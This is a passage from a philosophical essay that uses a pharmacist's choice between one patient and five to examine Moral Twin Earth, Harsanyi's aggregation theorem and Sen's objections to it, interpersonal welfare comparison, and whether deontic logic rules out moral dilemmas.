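The second step is to look for the property that fits. "Shortening lives" won't do for X, because breaking a promise to meet someone for lunch doesn't shorten anybody's life. "Causing losses that exceed the gains" fits better, though not perfectly, since some broken promises cause hardly any loss. On this approach, the best candidate gets the name if it fits well enough. Treating the five would then be wrong in the original version of Ana's case, because Ana would lose 40 years and the others would gain only 30.

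Another candidate, "either breaking a promise merely for convenience or saving fewer people than one could", also fits the four statements, and it makes treating Ana wrong. A fifth statement might decide between the two candidates, for example that it is wrong to break a life-or-death promise even to save a larger number of people. But suppose that, even after full reflection, half the population accepts this statement and half denies it. If the definition includes both opinions, no candidate can fit all of it. If it includes neither, both candidates remain and the definition doesn't settle Ana's case. If each half of the population gets its own definition, the two halves mean different things by "wrong" and can both be right, which is the Moral Twin Earth problem within a single population.

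In 2009, Horgan and Timmons used their argument against theories like Jackson's. Elliott and Isserow reply that two people can mean different things by a word and still really disagree. In one of their examples, Kano comes from Outworld, where "conscious" means "able to speak". He tells Sonya, who is from Earthrealm, that it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun. She misunderstands him, but they still disagree, because some conscious beings can speak and she thinks torturing those is wrong too.

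In the main example, Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory and Kano says that it isn't. Elliott and Isserow grant that both statements may be true, given what each person means by "obligatory". But Sonya also believes, and Kano denies, that there are usually especially weighty reasons to give to charity, apart from self-interest. This claim contains no moral words, so they can't both be right about it. Such a conflict is likely whenever two communities connect their moral words to the rest of life in similar ways but apply them to different acts. If people on Outworld called acts "right" only when they involved vigorous exercise, we would conclude that they were talking about something else.

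The argument works best if both sides mean the same thing by "reason". Elliott and Isserow consider the possibility that this word also needs a separate network definition on each planet. They reply that the two communities' theories would then probably conflict over things that are not evaluative. That may well be true, but a dispute about how people tend to behave, for example, seems rather different from the one Sonya and Kano thought they were having.

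Their paper also warns against a misreading that would make Jackson's theory trivial. If "obligatory" just meant "on the list of acts that people call obligatory", common moral opinion would automatically be true. But the list is only part of the word's role, which also includes links to reasons, motives and blame. So most people could think the pharmacist should save the five and be wrong.

### Could morality have no exact definition?

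The AI researcher Richard Ngo suspects that no ethical theory can give acceptable answers to every moral dilemma and also be as simple, precise and free of arbitrary exceptions as we would like. His main reason is that people's intuitive reactions evolved in response to situations their ancestors met, under many different and sometimes conflicting pressures, so there is little reason to expect them to add up to a consistent theory for cases on a much larger scale. For example, most people think that killing a child is terrible and that deciding not to have one is fine. Yet many also think that human extinction would be terrible whether it happened because everyone died or because nobody had children. A simple principle that supports both reactions is hard to find.

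His other reason is that ordinary concepts have *open texture*, meaning that there is often no uniquely correct way to make them exact. We know roughly what a table is, but the concept has no exact boundary separating tables from desks and benches. The concept of being alive is also inexact, as viruses and embryos show. Ngo thinks it unlikely that anyone will find precise criteria for contentment or boredom, and moral judgements often depend on such things. He expects that the theories we end up accepting will sometimes provide no answer, or include a vague claim but rule out every precise version of it, or have one principle replace another at some arbitrary number of lives.

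Kovesi had also written about tables, and he drew a more hopeful conclusion. Tables can have three legs or four and be made of wood or iron, but we have the concept because people who sit on chairs need a flat surface at a convenient height. Anyone who understands that need can usually tell whether an unfamiliar object is a table without a complete list of features. Perhaps moral words also have a purpose that helps us apply them to new cases. Kovesi accepted, however, that it might be impossible to state the purpose once and for all, since needs and conventions change.

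A better answer to Ngo is that an exact definition doesn't have to preserve every intuition. Biologists made the concept of fish more useful by excluding whales, and an explication of "good" could likewise give up some of our reactions to children or extinction. It also isn't much of a problem in itself that our intuitions first formed on small cases. People presumably learned to count with small collections, and arithmetic still gives exact answers about numbers that nobody could count to. But everyone who extends arithmetic to large numbers gets the same results, whereas people who extend their moral intuitions to huge populations do not. Ngo thinks there may be no good reason to prefer one extension to another. He also argues that appeals to what an idealised version of ourselves would believe have a similar problem, because there are many ways to idealise a person. This is a problem for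 Jackson too, who needs moral opinion to mature in only one way.

### What the pharmacist can conclude

Prior's consistent naturalist reaches a verdict most quickly. If he defines "good" as "yielding the most years of life", treating Ana is good, but this means only that treating her yields the most years of life.

Moore's own theory requires more information. In *Principia Ethica* he called an act right when it leads to what is good, and he thought the most valuable things by far were the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. The pharmacist would have to estimate how much of these each patient's extra years would contain. The result could favour either side, and it depends on judgements of value that Moore believed no evidence could support.

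If "good" works like "water", the pharmacist has to wait until someone discovers which property regulates his community's use of the word. A pharmacist on Moral Twin Earth might then correctly reach the opposite verdict. On Hare's account, the first pharmacist decides which act he would commend to anyone in his position, even if he himself were Ana or one of the five. This lets him reach a verdict, but another pharmacist who knows the same facts could commend the other act without misusing any words.

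Jackson's method gives a verdict if mature opinion agrees on how to weigh a promise against extra lives. But the pharmacist can't consult mature opinion today, and current opinion may be mistaken. If Ngo is right, the best available theory might not cover Ana's case, or it might require the pharmacist to keep his promise unless breaking it would save at least a certain number of extra lives. Treating the five saves four more people than treating Ana, so he should treat the five if the threshold is four but Ana if it is five, and he may have no good argument for either number.

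## What must be specified before "utilitarian" names one theory?

A utilitarian pharmacist seems better placed than the others, because he can decide Ana's case by arithmetic. But he first has to know what to add up, and two people who both call themselves utilitarians may add up different things. (Psychologists use the word more loosely still, for any judgement that favours harming one person to save several.)

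The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, divides the textbook theory into three parts:

- an account of welfare, namely hedonism, on which welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain;
- a rule for combining the welfare of different people, namely addition;
- a link between good outcomes and right action, namely that one ought to bring about the best available outcome.

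If w₁ is the first person's welfare, w₂ the second's, and so on up to the nth, the value of an outcome is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The early utilitarians hardly defended the addition. Bentham told his readers to sum up an act's good and bad tendencies for each person and "take the balance", but he didn't explain why they should sum the numbers rather than combine them in some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, find that John Stuart Mill, Sidgwick and Hare argued for utilitarianism but also took the summing for granted.

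The economist Amartya Sen divided the theory differently, into three claims, and *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982) uses his division. *Welfarism* is the claim that an outcome's value depends only on the welfare of the people in it. *Sum-ranking* is the claim that one should compare outcomes by adding up that welfare. *Consequentialism* is the claim that one should choose acts by the value of their outcomes. This division separates the claim that only welfare matters from the claim that one should add it up, and it doesn't specify what welfare is.

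People can reject any one of Sen's three claims and keep the others. Someone who thinks a broken promise makes an outcome worse in itself, even if nobody's life goes worse, rejects welfarism. Someone who rejects only sum-ranking might judge outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, a rule that economists adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. In the pharmacy this rule produces a tie, because somebody dies at once whatever the pharmacist does. The usual tie-breaker is to compare the next worst off. If the pharmacist treats Ana, the next worst off also dies at once, but if he treats the five, the next worst off gets 6 years, so the tie-breaker favours the five. If the five would again gain 9 years each, a pharmacist who rejects consequentialism could agree that saving them has the better outcome and still think he must keep his promise to Ana.

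Sen and Williams object to how much information the three claims together discard. Welfarism reduces everything about the six patients to six numbers. Sum-ranking adds these into one total, so who has what no longer matters. Consequentialism then makes the rightness of the act depend on that total alone. Sen and Williams compare the people in a utilitarian calculation to individual petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption. A pharmacist can't tell from the totals alone, 40 and 30, that one person would get all of the 40, or that he promised her the drug. A utilitarian would reply that these facts matter when they affect someone's welfare, and that the totals already include any such effects.

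### Further choices

Someone who accepts all of Sen's claims still has to decide what welfare is. Bentham measured it by pleasure and pain, while Hare measured it by the satisfaction of desires. Suppose Ana's illness would make each of her 40 years half as pleasant as a healthy year, but she wants to live them as much as anyone wants to live. If we measure welfare by pleasure, her years are worth 20 healthy years, less than the five people's 30. If we measure it by the strength of her desire, they may well be worth the full 40.

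Most theories based on desires or preferences don't count all of them. Hare counted the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. The economist John Harsanyi also left out preferences that express sadism, envy, resentment or malice, so on his view the pharmacist should ignore any spiteful pleasure one of the five would take in outliving Ana. Sen and Williams point out that this exclusion rests on a moral view about goodwill towards others, not on the idea of a preference. Harsanyi's definition of utility therefore includes a moral premise. Sen and Williams also ask how far anyone can redefine "utility" before the name "utilitarian" no longer fits the theory. The economist Peter Hammond revised "utility" to take account of rights, among other things, and admitted that the result might have little to do with what individuals prefer.

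A utilitarian must also choose whether to apply the test to acts or to rules. An act utilitarian asks which act has the best outcome. A rule utilitarian asks which rules would have the best outcome if people generally followed them, and then requires people to follow those rules. If the five would gain 9 years each, an act utilitarian who counts years will break the promise. A rule utilitarian may keep it, because patients who couldn't rely on a pharmacist's word might hoard drugs, and hoarding could lose more years than breaking promises saved.

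Hare held a two-level view of this kind. In ordinary life, people should follow simple principles they learned as children and would be very reluctant to break. When they have time and a cool head, they should use utilitarian reasoning to select those principles. Sen and Williams doubt that one person can easily do both. The pharmacist would have to believe in keeping promises while also regarding that belief as a means of producing welfare.

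Utilitarians also disagree about whether to judge an act by its actual outcome or its expected outcome, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the drug is certain to work for the five but has only a 70 per cent chance of working for Ana. Her expected gain is 0.7 × 40 = 28 years, less than the five's 30, so a utilitarian who goes by expected outcomes treats the five. If the drug would have worked for Ana, a utilitarian who goes by actual outcomes must say that treating her would have been right, although the pharmacist could not have known this.

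Finally, a utilitarian must specify whose welfare counts. Ana may have children who would grieve for her, and so may the five. Many utilitarians also count animals. Those who compare populations of different sizes need a further rule, because total and average welfare can then rank the outcomes differently.

### Years and square roots

Suppose the pharmacist has made all these choices. He judges acts, he is certain of the outcomes, and he counts only the six patients, who would all be equally healthy and happy for as long as they lived. He still needs to know how much welfare a life of a given length contains.

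If welfare is proportional to years, Ana's 40 outweigh the five's 30, as before, and he should treat her. But he might think that extra years matter less and less as a life gets longer, and measure welfare by the square root of years. Treating Ana then produces √40, or about 6.3 units, while treating the five produces 5 × √6, or about 12.2, so he should treat the five. On this scale, a patient's first six years after treatment add about 2.4 units, while the last six of Ana's 40 add only about 0.5.

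Both calculations apply the formula for W correctly. To choose between them, the pharmacist needs a way to measure differences in welfare. He has to know whether the step from 10 years to 40 is bigger than the step from none to 10, and by how much. Knowing only that 40 years are better for a person than 10 isn't enough.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi thought that gambles could provide the measure, and in 1955 he used them to argue for the addition as well. He relied on a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. Suppose immediate death gets the number 0 and 40 years of life gets 1. The number for 10 years then depends on which gamble between death and 40 years is exactly as good for Ana as 10 years for certain. 10 years gets 0.5 if that gamble has an even chance of each outcome, and 0.9 if it has a 90 per cent chance of the 40 years. Numbers assigned this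 way are her *von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, and one gamble is better for her than another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

The method works only if her ranking of gambles obeys the four axioms of expected utility theory that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list. The ranking must compare any two gambles, and it must be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles must not change which is better. And nothing may be so good or so bad that a small enough probability could not offset it. If the ranking meets these conditions, it fixes the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

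Harsanyi's *aggregation theorem* has three conditions. (He stated them in terms of preferences, but Greaves and other philosophers state them in terms of what is better for each person and better overall.)

- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
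- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *Pareto condition*.

These premises imply that one gamble is better overall than another exactly when the sum of everyone's expected utilities is higher, given a suitable unit for each person's scale, even though none of the premises mentions adding different people's welfare.

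Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs hardly any mathematics, and it works just as well with patients as with the pieces of fruit they use. Take Ana and one of the five, Ben, and compare two ways of using a fair coin. In the first, both get the drug on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, Ana alone gets it on heads and Ben alone gets it on tails. Ana has an even chance of treatment either way, and so does Ben, so the two gambles are equally good for each of them. By the Pareto condition, they are equally good overall. Since the overall ranking obeys the axioms, the value of each gamble is the average of the values of its two possible results. The two averages are equal, so

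value of treating both + value of treating neither = value of treating Ana alone + value of treating Ben alone

If we set the value of treating neither at zero, the value of treating both is the sum of the values of treating each alone.

When gambles affect only Ana, the Pareto condition makes their overall ranking match their ranking by how good they are for her. If two scales give the same ranking of gambles by expected value, they can differ only in zero and unit. So the value of giving Ana a certain number of years, and Ben none, is her utility for those years multiplied by a fixed positive weight. The same is true for Ben, with his own weight, so the value of any outcome is a weighted sum of their utilities. We can then choose units of utility that make both weights 1. The proof assumes that any result for Ana can occur together with any result for Ben, an assumption Harsanyi didn't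 state at first.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject one of the conditions, and the coin example shows which one they might reject. The first gamble guarantees that Ana and Ben fare equally, while the second guarantees that one lives and the other dies. People who value equality for its own sake may think the first gamble is better even though it is no better for either patient, in which case they should reject the Pareto condition for gambles.

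Others object to applying the axioms to the overall ranking, as the economist Peter Diamond did in 1967. On those axioms, tossing a coin between two outcomes can't be better than both of them, because its value is the average of theirs. But someone who wants the pharmacist to toss a coin between two patients, as Taurek might, may think the toss is better than picking either one, because it gives both a fair chance. A defender of the axioms can reply that if fairness matters, "Ana gets the drug after a fair toss" and "Ana gets the drug because he picked her" are different outcomes. That answers the objection, but it is incompatible with welfarism unless the two outcomes differ in someone's welfare.

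### One ranking, two descriptions

Now suppose that for each of the six patients, 10 certain years are exactly as good as an even chance of 40 years or immediate death. The square root of years fits this, since √10 is half of √40. Suppose it also fits all their other rankings of gambles, and that the pharmacist gives every patient's scale the same weight. If he accepts Harsanyi's conditions, he has to add up the square roots, so he treats the five.

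His ranking of outcomes is now definite, but he can describe it in two ways. If he says that welfare is the square root of years of life and that he maximises the sum of welfare, he is a utilitarian. If he says that welfare is years of life and that a gain in welfare matters more the less welfare the recipient has, he is a *prioritarian*. Prioritarians don't object to inequality as such, because the weight they give to a person's gain depends on how badly off that person is, not on how that person compares with others.

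Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, make the same point by supposing that each person's true welfare is the cube of their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. Ranking lotteries by the sum of these utilities is then the same as ranking them by the sum of the cube roots of welfare, and the order of the lotteries does not change.

The theorem still has content despite the two descriptions, because it ties how risk is treated within one life to how inequality is treated between lives. Suppose instead that gambles are good for the patients in proportion to expected years, so that an even chance of 40 years is as good as 20 for certain. Harsanyi's conditions then require the pharmacist to add up years, and if he gives the patients equal weight, he treats Ana.

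A prioritarian who measures welfare in years can't accept this. Suppose the pharmacist can either give Ana and Ben 10 years each or toss a coin and give 22 years to the winner and none to the loser. The toss offers each of them 11 expected years, so it is better for both, and by the Pareto condition it is better overall. But if the prioritarian weights years by their square roots, 10 years for each of two people are worth about 6.3 in total and 22 years for one person only about 4.7, so the toss is certain to end in an outcome she considers worse. She therefore has to reject either the Pareto condition or the axioms for the overall ranking, however she defines her terms.

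### Does utility measure welfare?

Sen argued that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism. Utilitarians care about the sum of welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem is about the sum of numbers that describe how gambles compare. Those numbers put risk-free outcomes in the right order, since they are higher for 40 years than for 10. But so does any scale that rises with years, including the number of years itself, and the theorem doesn't show that differences between Harsanyi's numbers match differences in welfare. John Weymark formalized the objection in 1991 and concluded that it doesn't matter whether the overall ranking looks like a plain sum, because this depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

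Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to act exactly like a utilitarian while using terminology that hid it, and called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". As Greaves notes, this reply misses Sen's point. If welfare really is years of life, adding up the square roots of those years is a rival theory to utilitarianism, not the same theory under another name.

An extra premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, would close the gap. It says that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. Utility and welfare would then differ only in zero and unit, and the utilitarian description would be correct. But the hypothesis implies that an even chance of doubling a person's welfare or reducing it to zero is as good for her as keeping what she has, which many people would doubt. As indirect support,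 Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that if everyone's welfare must count in the same way, Harsanyi's conditions require the same attitude to risk for everyone, and risk neutrality might seem the least arbitrary choice. This support is fairly weak, since one could also avoid imposing any single attitude by giving up one of the conditions.

Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way, arguing that before decision theory "well-being" had no settled scale, so there was no fact about whether utility measured it correctly. In one of her examples, people moving cubic packages through doorways can easily tell which of two packages is bigger. But there is no answer to whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until they decide whether "twice as big" means twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume.

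Physicists once faced a similar problem with "mass". Newtonians held that an object's momentum was its mass times its velocity, and that its mass didn't change with its speed. Relativity theory has one quantity that fits the first claim and another that fits the second, but none that fits both. Later textbook writers picked one and called it mass. Newtonian usage had left both options open, so this choice neither reported what Newtonians had meant all along nor changed the subject. Greaves thinks Harsanyi did the same for "well-being", and that he should have said he was stipulating a scale and then proving that the good is a sum on that scale. This is close to what Carnap called explication, with the theorem as evidence that the stipulation is fruitful.

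If Greaves is right that the meaning of "well-being" was unsettled, Sen and Harsanyi were arguing about a word. Utilities have the advantage that they come from comparisons of how good gambles are, so they reflect how much a change matters to the person. A scale based on something like the firing rate of neurons might not, though it might correspond to a more natural division in the world. Greaves thinks such considerations make it less likely that "well-being" always meant something other than utility, but admits the argument is sketchy.

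Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe six other ways to set a scale, and some give different verdicts in the pharmacy. In the *time trade-off* method, which health economists use, a state of health gets the value ½ if living two years in it is as good as living one year in good health. The method assumes that a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare of its years, so with equally healthy patients it measures welfare by years and favours Ana. In another method, people compare changes directly. For example, they might judge whether going from immediate death to 10 years is as great an improvement as going from 10 years to 40. On the square-root scale it is, because each step adds about 3.16.

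This last question is the hardest one for Greaves. A patient might reply, "No, the thirty years are worth more to me. I'd only take the ten because I hate gambling with my life." If that can be plainly true in the ordinary sense of "well-being", then the ordinary sense already had enough of a scale to rule out the square root, and Harsanyi was using the word for something else. Greaves needs such remarks to be neither clearly true nor clearly false. She accepts that ordinary usage settles some comparisons, for example that a hundred dollars improves a person's life more when they are poor than when they are comfortable. It is hard to say how many it settles.

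Whether the quarrel affects the pharmacist's decision depends on what he already accepts. If he accepts Harsanyi's conditions, he knows what to do once he knows how good each gamble is for each patient and how to weigh their scales against one another. He doesn't need to settle what his theory is called. But if he starts from the principle that one should maximise the sum of welfare, he can't apply it until someone chooses the scale, and that choice determines whether Ana lives.

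### Two formal replies

The philosopher John Broome argued that expected utility theory itself singles out the usual numbers. The theory includes both a ranking of gambles and an operation for mixing two gambles into one, and Broome thought that this operation fixed the distances between the numbers. Weymark (2004), in an early version of a paper on measurement theory, showed that the objection to Harsanyi survives this addition. In the pharmacy example, we can label 10 years with the number 10 and 40 years with the number 40, then combine labels by averaging their square roots and squaring the result, instead of averaging the labels themselves. An even chance of 40 years or none then gets the number 10, the same as 10 certain years. The new numbers rank the gambles just as well as the old ones, though the rule for combining them is clumsier.

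In the published version of *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark granted that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored. But he argued that this feature gives no compelling moral reason to prefer the usual numbers. He found that another of Broome's proposals relies on comparing the strength of people's preferences, which might well fix a scale but isn't part of expected utility theory.

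Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, responded to Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent notion of welfare by supplying one. They imagined a utilitarian of the old kind, who has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by the sum, but has not considered gambles. They then assumed that he could extend his ranking to gambles in a way that met Harsanyi's conditions. By the theorem, the extended ranking must follow a sum of people's utilities, possibly weighted. For riskless outcomes, it must also follow the sum of his own welfare measures. When people's circumstances can vary enough, two sums can produce the same ranking only if they match term by term, apart from zero and unit, so his measure of each person's welfare must agree with that person's utility.

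Suppose this utilitarian measures welfare in years, while the value of a gamble to a patient is the expected square root of the years. He thinks that 20 years each for Ana and Ben is as good as 40 for either one and none for the other. If he extended his ranking in the way Harsanyi requires, he would have to add up square roots, with equal weights because he doesn't care which of the two gets the 40. But the total is about 8.9 (2 × √20) when each gets 20 years and about 6.3 (√40) when one gets all 40, so the outcomes can't be equally good. He has to give up years as his measure, reject one of the conditions, or deny that 10 certain years are as good for a patient as an even chance of 40 years or none.

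Fleurbaey and Mongin think this answers Sen without begging the question, because no single assumption in their argument equates utility with welfare. They concede that people can still avoid the conclusion by rejecting Harsanyi's conditions, and they consider some of the reasons for doing so weighty. Greaves objected to an earlier draft of their argument that if "well-being" has no settled scale, the measure they attribute to the old-fashioned utilitarian doesn't stand for anything definite, and a proof about it is only uninterpreted mathematics. But the proof may still be useful to someone who thinks he has such a measure, because it shows that he can't choose his scale for welfare and his view of risk separately and still keep all of Harsanyi's conditions.

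### Comparing Ana with the five

Even if everyone agreed that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measures welfare, the pharmacist would still have a problem. Each patient's choices between gambles fix only that patient's scale, and the unit is arbitrary. He gave every scale the same weight when he compared √40 with 5 × √6. If he doubles all of Ana's numbers, they represent her choices between gambles just as well, but her total rises from 6.3 to about 12.6. That is more than the other five patients' total of 12.2, so he should now treat Ana.

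He could cancel the change by halving the weight on her utility, as Fleurbaey and colleagues explain, but then he needs a reason to choose one weight over another. Greaves accepts this criticism of Harsanyi and treats it separately from the argument about "well-being". Harsanyi's three conditions establish at most a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Swapping Ana's level with Ben's must then make no difference, which is possible only if the same scale applies to both. But the pharmacist has to know when Ana and Ben are at the same level, and nobody could derive that from their choices between gambles. It seems natural to assume that people with equal years in equal health are at the same level, and this assumption about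 their lives may be good enough for many purposes.

Harsanyi himself compared people's welfare by imagining being in their place, with their tastes, upbringing and values. In his *impartial observer theorem*, someone ranks outcomes as if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the pharmacy, she would have one chance in six of 40 years if Ana got the drug, and five chances in six of 6 years if the others did. On the square-root scale these are worth about 1.05 and 2.04, so she would treat the five. If she went by expected years, she would treat Ana, because that gives her about 6.7 years (40 ÷ 6) rather than 5 (30 ÷ 6). Either way, she has to rank both being Ana with 40 years and being Ben with 6, so she compares their welfare by comparing two positions she might occupy.

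In a chapter of the volume that Fleurbaey and colleagues edited, the economist Robert Sugden doubts that such comparisons have one correct answer. Harsanyi had described comparing his own enjoyment of a new car with a friend's enjoyment of a new sailboat. Sugden allows that someone making this comparison could imagine the friend's experience accurately. But they would then have to decide which experience they would rather have, and Sugden sees no reason why everyone who was fully informed and reasoned carefully would decide the same way. If such people would disagree, two impartial observers could weigh Ana's years differently without either being mistaken.

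Another proposal, from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, is to use the smallest difference a person can notice as a common unit. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, develop this proposal and argue that data on consumers' choices are enough to apply it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, on measures of this type, a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same improvement. If Ana noticed differences twice as fine as the others, she would count for twice as much, and on the square-root scale she would get the drug. It isn't obvious that sharper perception should give anyone a stronger claim to medicine.

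Harsanyi also answered people who think such comparisons are meaningless, arguing that anyone whose moral ranking meets his conditions must act as if they were making the comparisons. With square-root utilities and equal weights among the five, the pharmacist who treats the five acts as if a unit on Ana's scale counts for less than about 1.94 units on theirs. If he treats Ana, he acts as if it counts for at least that much.

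## Can the logic of "ought" rule out dilemmas?

A utilitarian pharmacist never faces a genuine dilemma. He has only a few options, so at least one has an outcome as good as any other's, and he does right by choosing it. People who think promises matter in themselves have no such guarantee. But some philosophers argue that the logic of "ought" rules out genuine dilemmas, whichever moral theory is true.

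In deontic logic, OA means that the agent ought, all things considered, to do A. Let A be treating Ana and B be treating the five. If the pharmacist's case is a genuine dilemma, three things are true:

- OA: he ought to treat Ana.
- OB: he ought to treat the five.
- He cannot do both A and B.

These statements don't contradict one another. The negation of OA is ¬OA, "it is not the case that he ought to treat Ana", and no statement on the list means that. Even OA and O¬A, "he ought not to treat Ana", are not contradictory by themselves. A man can promise to go to a wedding and also promise not to go, and both statements about what he promised will be true. "Ought" might work the same way.

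The rules behind a dilemma can be consistent too. In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Marcus defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Keep your promises" and "save as many people as you can" pass this test, because in some possible world no pharmacy ever runs short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this is no comfort to someone who faces the conflict in our world. A defence lawyer, for example, is supposed to keep her clients' confidences and to tell the court when a client commits perjury. She could follow both rules if clients never lied under oath.

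### Two derivations of a contradiction

To derive a contradiction, one has to add principles about "ought". The encyclopedia gives two arguments, and each adds a different pair.

The first argument uses *deontic consistency*, the principle that no act is both obligatory and forbidden (OA → ¬O¬A). It also uses a principle often called *inheritance*, which is that if a person ought to do something, he also ought to do whatever it unavoidably brings about. In symbols, this is □(A → B) → (OA → OB), where □ means "necessarily".

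1. OA.
2. OB.
3. He cannot do both A and B.
4. Necessarily, if he does B, he does not do A (from 3).
5. O¬A (from 2 and 4, by inheritance).
6. ¬O¬A (from 1, by deontic consistency).

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. Treating the five uses up the doses, so if the pharmacist ought to treat the five, he ought not to treat Ana, and then it can't also be true that he ought to treat her. The necessity in line 4 is physical rather than logical, since he can't treat all six only because he has just five doses. Standard systems usually state inheritance for logical necessity only, and in that form it doesn't yield line 5.

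The other argument combines the principle that "ought" implies "can" with *agglomeration*, (OA & OB) → O(A & B), which says that if a person ought to do each of two acts, he ought to do both.

1. OA.
2. OB.
3. He cannot do both A and B.
4. O(A & B) (from 1 and 2, by agglomeration).
5. ¬O(A & B) (from 3, because "ought" implies "can").

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas therefore has to reject at least one principle from each pair.

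### What believers in dilemmas give up

Most of the debate has been about the second argument. In 1962, E. J. Lemmon took dilemmas to show that "ought" does not imply "can". Bernard Williams, in 1965, kept the principle that "ought" implies "can" and rejected agglomeration, as did Bas van Fraassen in 1973. Williams pointed out that a person caught in a conflict thinks he ought to do each of two things but doesn't think he ought to do both, just as he can do each but can't do both.

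There are other reasons to doubt that "ought" implies "can". In one example, Adams ought to meet Brown in a bar at 5 p.m. and has to leave work by 4:30 to get there, but he decides to stay at his desk. From 4:30 he can't get to the bar on time, so the principle implies that he is no longer obliged to. That seems to let him off too easily. One could reply that he was obliged to leave by 4:30 and did wrong by staying. Even someone who accepts the counterexample could still hold that "ought" implies "can" unless the inability is the agent's own fault. The pharmacist isn't to blame for the shortage, so this weaker principle is enough for the second argument.

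Rejecting agglomeration altogether blocks some inferences we want to make. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, borrows the example of Smith, whose country's laws oblige him either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. As a pacifist, he ought not to fight. We want to conclude that he ought to perform the alternative service, but this requires combining his two obligations into one. Beirlaen therefore proposes a restricted rule that combines two obligations only if the agent can fulfil both. This rule combines Smith's obligations but not the pharmacist's.

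If the pharmacist also accepts inheritance, this rule implies that he ought to set fire to the shop. He ought to treat Ana, so by inheritance he ought to either treat Ana or set fire to the shop. He also ought to treat the five. He can fulfil both obligations by treating the five and setting fire to the shop, so the restricted rule combines them. But treating the five leaves him nothing for Ana, so he can fulfil the combined obligation only by setting the fire. By inheritance, he ought to set it. The same argument would work for any other act that he could combine with treating the five.

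Beirlaen could block the last step by limiting inheritance to what follows by logic alone, which is all Smith's case requires. But the agent would still have an obligation he could fulfil only by arson, so I doubt the restriction is enough by itself. Beirlaen left the details of the new logic to later work.

None of this helps with the first argument, which uses neither agglomeration nor the principle that "ought" implies "can". According to the encyclopedia, that argument's two principles, deontic consistency and inheritance, are harder to deny. Deontic consistency follows from the principles that whatever is obligatory is permissible and that an act is permissible if and only if it is not forbidden. A pharmacist who rejected deontic consistency would have to reject one of these as well. Lemmon himself observed that without deontic consistency, a deontic logic contains only truisms and paradoxes.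 Yet according to *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (McConnell 1978), both Lemmon and van Fraassen accepted inheritance, so if they also believed in dilemmas, they had to give up deontic consistency. The more common response is to reject inheritance.

### Are the principles true by meaning?

Philosophers who deny that dilemmas are possible, such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, generally regard the principles as conceptual truths. If they are right, someone who says that the pharmacist ought to do each of two incompatible acts misunderstands the word "ought", much as someone who speaks of a married bachelor misunderstands "bachelor".

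Whether they are right depends on what "ought" means. On deontic logicians' standard account, as van Fraassen describes it in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, a thing ought to be the case if and only if it holds in every ideal situation. Agglomeration then holds by definition. If the pharmacist treats Ana in every ideal situation and treats the five in every ideal situation, then he does both in every ideal situation.

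But the account doesn't specify which situations count as ideal. If they include situations in which he has ten doses, then OA and OB can both be true, as can O(A & B). If O(A & B) is true, he ought to treat all six people but can't, so "ought" does not imply "can". If only situations that he could bring about with his five doses count, there is no ideal situation in which he does both, so OA and OB can't both be true. The first choice fits when we use "ought" to say how things should have been, and the second when we use it to advise someone who has to act now. English speakers do both, so people who think that the principles are true by meaning may be right about one use and wrong about the other.

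The word "wrong" raises a similar problem. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which, whatever the agent does, she does something morally wrong that is an appropriate ground for blame or guilt. He adds that the less we imply by judging an act wrong, the less it matters whether there are genuine dilemmas. An opponent of dilemmas might agree that the pharmacist can't avoid doing wrong if this means only that he will leave somebody's claim unmet. The claim that he will do wrong whatever he does is much more disturbing, and much harder to believe, if it means that he will deserve condemnation.

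McConnell has an argument against dilemmas that doesn't rely on the meaning of "ought". People in apparent dilemmas ask for advice and later worry about whether they did the right thing, and both reactions seem reasonable. But if Sartre's student really is in a dilemma, and knows it, an honest friend can only tell him that he ought to join the fight and also ought to stay with his mother, which he already knows. Worrying afterwards would be pointless too, because he would know that he had failed to do something he ought to have done.

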